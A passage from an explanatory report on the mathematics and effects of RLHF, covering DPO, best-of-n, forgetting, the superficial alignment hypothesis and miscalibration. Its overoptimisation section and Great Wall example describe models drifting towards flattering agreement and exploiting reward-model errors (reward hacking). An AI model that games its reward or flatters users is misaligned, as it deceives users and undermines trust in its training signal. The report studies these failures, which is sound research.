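$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

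Substituting this for the score in the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

For A, B and C, the values of $e^r$ are 4, 6 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, multiplying these values by the original probabilities gives 2, 1.8 and 0.2, and dividing by the total of 4 gives 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. With $\beta = 0.25$, the values are first raised to the fourth power, which gives 256, 1,296 and 1.

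| Policy | A, friendly correction | B, warm agreement | C, curt correction | KL divergence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.23 |
| β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.50 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.60 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0004 | 0.51 | 1.69 |

The reward model in this example captures the raters' preferences without error. They prefer B to A in 60% of comparisons, which are odds of 1.5 to 1. At $\beta = 0.25$, training multiplies the model's own odds of giving B rather than A by $1.5^4$, or about 5. The model originally favoured A, the true answer, but now gives B 75% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, it would give B 97% of the time. The same exponential factor reduces variety in chat models by concentrating probability on whatever scores highest.

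Training stops at this point because, once the penalty is subtracted, all three responses have the same score and no sample is better than expected. At $\beta = 1$, B's score is 1.79 minus $\log(0.45/0.30)$, which is 1.39. A's score stays at 1.39 because its probability hasn't changed, and C's rises from 0 to 1.39 because it has become less likely.

Shapira and colleagues note that algorithms such as PPO approximate this solution when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. According to their analysis, optimisation can amplify a bias like the one towards B but doesn't create it, so the bias must already be present in the score.

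### Responses the reference model never gives

If the SFT model never corrected users, A and C would stay at zero for every value of $\beta$, however much raters liked corrections, because multiplying zero by any factor leaves zero. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related bound. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can't raise or lower any response's probability by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 55 at $\beta = 0.25$.

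A real network almost never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, but a response can be so rare that training is unlikely to sample it. Suppose A had a probability of one in a million, B had the rest, and raters preferred A 97% of the time. The formula with $\beta = 0.25$ would raise A's probability to about one half, but training would have to sample about a million responses to this prompt, on average, to get A once.

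The formula also treats every prompt separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. If the model sometimes corrects other popular myths and those corrections score well, it may become more inclined to correct people in general. A could then become common enough on the Great Wall prompt for training to sample and reward it. Training can therefore overcome the zero more easily for habits such as correcting people than for facts, because the model can't learn how wide the wall is from correcting other myths. Bad habits can spread the same way, so rewarding warm agreement on questions of taste could make B more likely too.

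### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the best policy also gives a way to skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the rearranged version, in which the score equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so this shared term cancels:

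$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded comparisons. This is the reward model's loss from the previous stage, with the policy's probability ratios in place of scores.

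Before training, all the ratios are 1, so the model's predicted chance that B beats A is 50%. If raters choose B 60% of the time, DPO adjusts the policy until the prediction is 60%. The policy from the table with $\beta = 0.25$ gives this prediction. B's probability has grown by a factor of about 2.5 and A's has roughly halved, so B's ratio is about 5.06 times A's. Raising 5.06 to the power $\beta$ gives $5.06^{0.25} \approx 1.5$, which is odds of 60 to 40.

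DPO is simpler than PPO because it involves no sampling, value function or separate reward model, but its loss covers only the responses in the dataset. Suppose the data compares A with B and never includes C, the curt correction. With $\beta = 1$, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 fits these comparisons perfectly. So does a policy that gives them 0.10, 0.09 and 0.81. In the second policy, A has fallen to a fifth of its old probability and B to three tenths, so B's factor is still 1.5 times A's. PPO would soon sample C, score it and lower its probability.

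Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent people's preferences well. A separate reward model can work better when comparisons are scarce or the assumed form of the preferences is wrong.

### Best-of-n selection

A reward model can also improve answers with no further training. In best-of-$n$ selection, the model generates $n$ responses to a prompt and the user sees the one with the highest score. With four samples from the SFT model in the example, the user sees B unless none of them is B, which has probability $0.7^4$, or 24%. The user gets B 76% of the time, A 24% and C 0.2%, almost the same as after training with $\beta = 0.25$.

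Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores. Even if raters preferred B to A only 51% of the time, best-of-$n$ would show the user B 76% of the time, while the exponential formula would barely favour B. Shapira and colleagues show that selection multiplies a response's probability by a power of its rank among the model's responses, so it also amplifies whatever is common among high-scoring responses.

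If no two samples tie, the KL divergence from the original model has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 0.64 for four samples, 1.84 for sixteen and 5.9 for a thousand. In the example it is only 0.52 for four samples, because identical responses tie. The divergence grows slowly, but the computation needed for each answer grows in proportion to $n$. Training is done once, and afterwards the model can answer with a single sample.

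### Why a model's own samples can help

PPO learns from responses sampled from the model being trained, while ordinary DPO learns from a fixed collection of responses. It isn't obvious why this difference should matter, since all of a reward model's information about people's preferences comes from its training comparisons, and sampling more responses adds no human judgements.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove that the two approaches lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, mainly that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of scores. They then tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with the Pythia family of open models, using DPO for both approaches and the same starting model, comparisons and settings. In the offline version, the policy learned directly from the human comparisons. In the online version,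 the policy wrote 25 new summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked them, and the policy then trained on the best and worst.

The online version still did better, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

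Several explanations did poorly in further tests:

- If extra samples simply made the optimisation easier, more of them should have helped. Adding prompts that nearly tripled the training set barely changed the win rate.
- If the reward model benefited from more varied data, the advantage should have disappeared with data from a single model. Online training still improved the offline policy.
- If offline training failed only because it strayed too far from the reference model, using the same charge in both versions should have closed the gap. It didn't, although the researchers accept that this is part of the story.

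Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A limited number of comparisons may be enough to learn a simple rule for what makes a summary good, but not to learn directly which words to write in every situation. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

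They also predicted that the advantage would vanish in two cases. In the first, summaries were only two words long, so writing one was hardly more complicated than judging it, and online training gained about 1 point. In the second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. A judge needs to know the reference to apply this rule, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training gained nothing in this second case.

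These predictions were correct, but they come from one kind of task. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for any improvement. The result supports training on new samples when the score is easy to learn, but it gives no reason to expect a benefit when judging an answer is as hard as producing one, as it can be with an obscure factual question.

### Online training and forgetting

Training a model on its own responses can also preserve its other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and had no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then measured performance on the new task and on six unrelated tests, including general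 knowledge, following instructions and programming.

At the same performance on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. Their scores on the old tests hardly changed, while supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered those scores sharply even when mathematics improved only slightly. A robot-control model trained to pick up a can showed a similar difference in how well it could still open and close drawers. The trade-off persisted in larger models, since supervised versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters also forgot.

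The best predictor of forgetting was how far a model had moved from its starting point on the new task, measured by KL divergence. This divergence averages over the original model's outputs, the reverse of the direction in the RLHF objective. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods in a small image-recognition experiment, and 71% in the language models.

The Great Wall example shows why reinforcement learning moves the model less than training on demonstrations does. Suppose a true response earns a reward of 1 and a false one earns 0, so A and C each earn 1 and B earns 0. Of the policies that are always right, the one nearest the SFT model removes B and keeps the ratio of A to C, giving A a probability of 0.71 and C 0.29. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, reinforcement learning with this kind of reward converges to this nearest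 policy. Training on demonstrations that always give A would instead raise the probability of A to 1. The resulting policy is also always right, but its KL divergence from the SFT model is 0.69, compared with 0.36 for the nearest policy.

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses and can make bad ones less likely. To separate these two effects, the researchers trained a model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones. It forgot about as little as with full reinforcement learning. A method that penalised wrong answers from another model led to about as much forgetting as SFT. The difference in forgetting therefore came from the source of the responses.

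Reinforcement learning isn't essential for limiting forgetting, either. In the image experiment, the researchers worked out which correct labels required the least change from the original model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

These rewards measured correctness rather than human preference, and the demonstrations came largely from other AI models, so the size of the difference may not carry over to RLHF. InstructGPT's scores on public tests fell despite its on-policy stage and KL penalty, though its training also included demonstrations.

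### When the score rises and quality falls

So far the example has assumed that the reward model predicts raters perfectly. Now add a response G, which apologises at length and answers nothing. Raters would rank it level with C, at 0, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 5. The SFT model produces G only once in a thousand times. The exponential formula gives these results, where real quality means the score that raters' actual choices would justify:

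| Policy | Share of responses that are G | Average score | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.1% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| β = 1 | 3.6% | 1.62 | 1.45 |
| β = 0.5 | 54% | 3.43 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.25 | 99.9% | 5.00 | 0.00 |

Light training improves the model because it mostly moves probability from C to B. Heavier training moves probability to the response that the reward model mistakenly overrates, so the score keeps rising while quality collapses. This is called overoptimisation. The error determines the outcome here, even though an error on such a rare response would hardly affect the reward model's measured accuracy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

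Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure the whole curve, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments of responses at every point would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. They held back a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

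The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score for best-of-$n$ and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bo}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$. The first formula, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, correctly predicted the results of later tests with up to 60,000 samples per prompt.

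Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, but four times as much data helped substantially. A larger policy gained less from training, probably because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

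Reinforcement learning reached the same improvement as best-of-$n$ only at a much higher KL divergence, so a given divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. Policies trained with and without a KL penalty had about the same gold score at any given divergence, so the penalty had no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be sensitive to their training settings.

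Part of the shortfall is a selection effect. If a score is true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring responses will tend to have positive errors. When both are normally distributed and the error has half the variance of true quality, only two thirds of any rise in the score reflects better quality, on average. True quality still rises with the score, so this kind of error alone can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. Something must go wrong specifically among the responses that optimisation favours, as with G.

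The problem also occurs in methods that train without a reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates under these methods, as judged by GPT-4, follow the same form of curve as in reinforcement learning. Correcting for length bias, which these methods share with reward models, didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the pattern in RLHF, DPO and selection among finished responses, and reports that it can appear before training completes one pass through the data.

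How far to train should depend on how much data the reward model has seen, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a rule for this. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

If $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, further training can still bring gains. Beyond that point the data can't support more improvement, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors. Because of the logarithm, the achievable improvement grows slowly as comparisons are added. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

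The proof treats the qualities of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise between responses, so the experimental support is important. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, drawn from 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than the alternatives they tried, including when they added noise to the labels.

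Other work tries to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compared a policy's internal states on eight overoptimised responses and eight normal ones, and found clear differences. Its method passes information from the policy's internal states to the reward model during training so that the score can adapt. Sixteen responses are weak evidence that these differences hold generally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, concludes that a high score isn't enough and that developers must also evaluate the finished model with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

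New human judgements would expose G, because raters don't like it, but they wouldn't expose B. Both sets of scaling experiments define quality by the gold model's scores, and a gold model with the same 60–40 lean as the raters would score the shift towards warm agreement as an improvement.

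## What the training changes in a chat model

A trained model may win more comparisons because its manner (tone, length and layout) has changed, because it more readily uses an ability it already had, or because it has gained a new ability. In the Great Wall example, a model that replaces the curt correction with the friendly one has changed only its manner. A base model's training text may have stated many times that nobody can see the wall from the Moon, yet the model may still continue the user's question with another quiz question because it needs a cue to use that fact. Changing a model's tone won't enable it to report the wall's width if it never stored that information.

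An overall preference rate mixes these changes together, so researchers need more specific measurements to tell them apart.

### InstructGPT's measured effects

Most of InstructGPT's gains look like a greater readiness to use abilities GPT-3 already had. Ouyang and colleagues found that it attempted the right task more often than GPT-3 and more often followed explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. In closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, GPT-3 made things up in 41% of responses and InstructGPT in 21%. Avoiding these inventions requires no new knowledge, because the prompt contains everything the model needs.

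Answers from memory improved too. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to give uninformative answers rather than false ones, while GPT-3 was worse at following the instruction.

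The results on toxic language depended on the instructions in the prompt. The researchers gave the models 1,729 text openings, some of them offensive, and had raters and an automatic classifier judge the continuations. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic. When instructed to write toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training therefore seems to have made the model better at following instructions without making it much more polite by default. The SFT model was the least toxic, but raters liked its continuations least, possibly because many were very short or broken.

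The training didn't clearly reduce bias. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to paired sentences that differ in whether they fit a stereotype. An unbiased model would split its probability evenly, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, while a 90–10 split gives 0.47 bits. InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3. When it was told to be respectful, its entropy was lower, which counts as more bias on this measure. The researchers found no clear pattern in which sentences it favoured. It seemed to give a higher probability to whichever sentence it favoured, stereotyped or not.

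Mixing ordinary text back into the training left some losses on standard tests. InstructGPT then overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, but stayed behind on two reading comprehension tests and on translation from French. Strengthening the KL penalty instead of adding ordinary text worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores. These tests don't show whether the model had lost the ability to read closely or had become less likely to use it in the test's format.

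Instruction following also carried over to areas with little training data. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 gave four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that wasn't fully correct. GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, which again suggests that training made the model more likely to use an ability it already had. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the effect and didn't count how often it occurred. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

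Some failures also persisted after training. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain return from its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because the training data contained too few prompts with false premises. The model also had trouble with prompts that set several constraints at once, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

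OpenAI tested ability more directly with its next large model, GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base version averaged 73.7% on a set of exams and the version trained with RLHF averaged 74.0%, so by this measure the training added almost nothing to the model's ability.

### The claim that training selects a style

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this impression into a general claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in its original training on text, and that later training, called post-training, teaches it which of the formats it knows to use with users. If so, a small number of demonstrations should be enough for post-training.

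To test this, they trained a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations, with no comparisons and no reinforcement learning. They took 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The questions varied widely, but the answers all sounded like a helpful assistant's. Crowdworkers compared the model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4, all as of April 2023. LIMA also usually beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 demonstrations written by another model.

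More demonstrations of the same kind didn't help. When the researchers trained a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its responses stayed flat. Filtering the answers for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale, and more varied questions also helped. LIMA was first trained without any example conversations, and 15 of its 42 replies in conversations failed. After the researchers added 30 example conversations, 1 of 46 failed. Thirty conversations seem far too few to teach a model to converse, so it probably had the ability already.

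These results support the hypothesis as it applies to how people judge a response's overall quality. They are weaker evidence about skills such as mathematics, because style strongly affects overall ratings. Raters preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of its comparisons with LIMA, so training on a thousand demonstrations did not match GPT-4's performance, though GPT-4's different base model may account for some of the difference.

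In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base version the same prompt and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. The base model also ranked that token first 77.7% of the time, and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", along with words used in refusals and warnings. The two models usually agreed on names and facts. They differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

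The change is larger than the percentages suggest. In a response of 200 tokens, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them can decide whether the answer is true. If the chat model begins its reply about the Great Wall with "Actually", the base model may well predict every later word of the correction, but after "Yes" it may predict every later word of the falsehood. Because the base model always sees the response so far, the test measures whether it can continue a good answer that the chat model has started. That is good evidence that the base model already had the content, but the choice of opening still affects more than style.

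Lin and colleagues then tried to replace the training with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, containing a general description of an assistant and three example answers in a chatbot's style. GPT-4 scored the responses to 800 ordinary prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored 200 responses to harmful requests for safety. This table gives the averages over all six criteria.

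| Model | Base model, simple template | Base model, three-example prompt | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt worked better than the developers' own training for the two stronger base models. It even led models to refuse requests. The smaller Llama's safety score rose from 1.57 to 4.29 with a prompt that included an example of refusing to help torture a friend who had stolen money. Human judges agreed with the AI judge's choices between responses 87.8% of the time. The open models remained weak at coding and mathematics with or without the prompt, and Lin and colleagues say such tasks may still need training.

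### Skills that keep improving with more data

The strongest objection to the hypothesis comes from tests with right and wrong answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples. They tested mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Performance kept rising with the number of examples $N$, following a power law:

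$$\text{performance} \approx c\,N^{b}$$

Under such a law, every tenfold increase in data multiplies performance by the same factor. If the exponent $b$ were 0.1, for example, the factor would be about 1.26. A model that only had to learn a format should level off early, as LIMA's ratings did. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that suitable post-training made models much better at using new knowledge to answer questions that combine facts. They call the hypothesis an oversimplification at best.

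Part of this disagreement comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a length in bits. Let $\theta$ be a model's weights, $T$ a task and $\delta$ a target score. The complexity of reaching that score is the length of the shortest program that gets there with the model's help:

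$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or some additional weights, plus the code to apply them. Standard software libraries don't count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that a base model makes many otherwise complex tasks achievable with short programs.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and larger programs hardly improved it further.

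This helps reconcile the two sides. A few hundred bytes are too few to teach arithmetic, so the base model must have had most of the skill already. The last part of the improvement takes much more post-training, which Raghavendra and colleagues would see as a curve that keeps rising. How much post-training a model needs therefore depends on the target score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared base models with their finished chat versions. As a base model, OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. In the post-trained version, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. They see this as the main effect of post-training, that good performance which used to need a long program now needs almost none. This report calls that change an increase in readiness.

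However, the best achievable scores also rose. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best result from any of their programs rose from 58.4% with the base model to 82.8% with the post-trained model in mathematics, and from 49.6% to 70.5% in instruction following. This suggests added ability, though some of the rise may reflect practice on similar questions, because the developers of both models had included training data for these two tests in their post-training.

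*Represented but misread* (2026) examined an ability that had declined after post-training, intervening on the models' internal states at several stages of training to locate the change. The models still represented the text as before but used that representation differently when answering. In some of them, including Gemma 3, less of the information reached the point where the model gives its answer. The hypothesis therefore held for how the models represent text, but not for the models as a whole. In contrast, the closest earlier study found that post-training had created a model's ability to recognise its own writing.

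In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) divided the change in a model's weights after training on preferences into a few dominant directions and a weaker remainder. Adding only the dominant part to the base model produced most of the visible change in behaviour, while adding only the remainder left the model almost unchanged. But when they confined training to the dominant directions, the model learned less than it did with full training, especially for tasks unlike its training examples. The main test of this used tasks whose answers a program could check, not open-ended conversation.

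### What would separate selecting from adding

This dispute is hard to settle because, strictly speaking, RLHF only selects among responses the reference model could already give, by rescaling their probabilities. But if it makes a very rare response common, the user gets something that the earlier model would, in practice, never have produced.

A useful test therefore has to limit the length of the prompt, the number of attempts and the number of demonstrations. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem 2% of the time, and the trained model 60%. If training only selected a skill the base model already had, a short prompt should bring the base model close to 60%. Correct solutions should also turn up in a moderate number of attempts, since 50 independent attempts at 2% each include at least one success 64% of the time. A small set of demonstrations should produce most of the gain.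 If training added the skill, no short prompt would come close to 60%, the gain would keep growing with more examples, and it would extend to problems outside the training data. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning on checked answers adds ability depends on tests of this kind.

By this standard, the evidence for selection is good for manner, answering instead of continuing, and refusing, all of which a prompt of three examples can bring out. In mathematics and coding, the steady gains from more data point to some addition, although no study here both makes a strong effort to prompt the base model and uses test problems that are certainly new. GPT-4's exam results suggest that RLHF in its 2023 form added little. Developers' post-training now includes much more mathematics and code, so human preferences may contribute little to improvements in a recent chat model's skills.

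### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, take the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

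$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The base version of GPT-4 was almost perfectly calibrated on a sample of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.007. After post-training it was 0.074, about ten times as high. The model's average exam score barely changed, so it knew about as much as before, but its probabilities had become a less reliable measure of whether its answers were right.

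Newer models follow the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and chat versions of six open models on MMLU, using the probabilities each model gave to the four answer options.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
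| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. The researchers also tested the chat models without the template that marks the user's and assistant's turns, to find out how much the conversational format contributed. On average, post-training alone raised the expected calibration error by 13.1 percentage points, and the template added another 2.7.

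In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the study of calibration to free-form answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 tests with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models, even very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many chat models were overconfident.

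Their explanation starts from the loss. Suppose that each question in some group has two possible answers, and a model gives its favourite a probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673, so training on text tends to remove the mismatch wherever the model can learn to recognise such questions. A reward for correct answers instead favours giving the same answer every time, because a model that always gives its favourite is right in 60% of cases, while one that gives it 60% of the time is right in only 52%. The reward therefore pushes the model's confidence, measured by sampling, towards 100%, while its accuracy can't rise above 60%. A KL penalty limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

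If this is correct, SFT should harm calibration less than training on preferences does, because it uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated, and the version trained further with DPO was significantly miscalibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, where SFT gave well-calibrated confidence and both DPO and reinforcement learning made it worse. On its classification tasks, the DPO comparisons paired the correct label with a random wrong one, so the harm doesn't require raters who like a confident tone, although a reward model that favors one would probably add to it.

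SFT can harm calibration, though. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes much of the miscalibration to instruction tuning and machine-written training data. Models can also be miscalibrated without post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues' base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it made up only a modest share of the samples.

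Some of the lost information about uncertainty seems recoverable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed chat models a question with an answer and asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. In half the tests the answer appeared as the model's own, and in the other half as something the user had written. The models were more confident in the identical answer when it appeared as their own, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the calibration error by 10 to 26 points. This needs no training, but it only helps when somebody asks for a confidence rating.

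Overconfidence can also come with greater sensitivity to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) asked base and chat versions of Llama 2 the same questions in different words, and the chat version's answers depended more on the phrasing. Combining the base version's answers to several phrasings hardly improved its calibration, because the probabilities from a single phrasing were already fairly reliable.

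Developers could try to prevent these losses, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that they have little reason to while most tests report only accuracy. Most users see a model's wording but not its probabilities, and a model that assigns high probability to a wrong answer will seldom add a warning.

### Narrower output

Chat models also give less varied responses after RLHF. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, using LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters that summarised posts or followed instructions. The RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike their training data, but their sampled responses to the same prompt were much more alike in wording and meaning. Their responses to different prompts were also more alike, though to a lesser extent.

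RLHF reduces the variety of a model's responses only if their scores differ or the training departs from the formula for the best policy. Under that formula, two responses with the same score keep the ratio of probabilities they had before training, however small $\beta$ is. If raters liked four jokes equally, for example, the model would still choose among them in the same proportions.

*Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, offers a reason why the scores would differ: people tend to prefer text that is typical. Psychologists have long found that familiar and easily processed things seem better. The researchers took pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, and found that the raters still tended to favour the one a base model considered more probable. They describe the learned score as true quality plus a bonus for typical text:

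$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Putting this score into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

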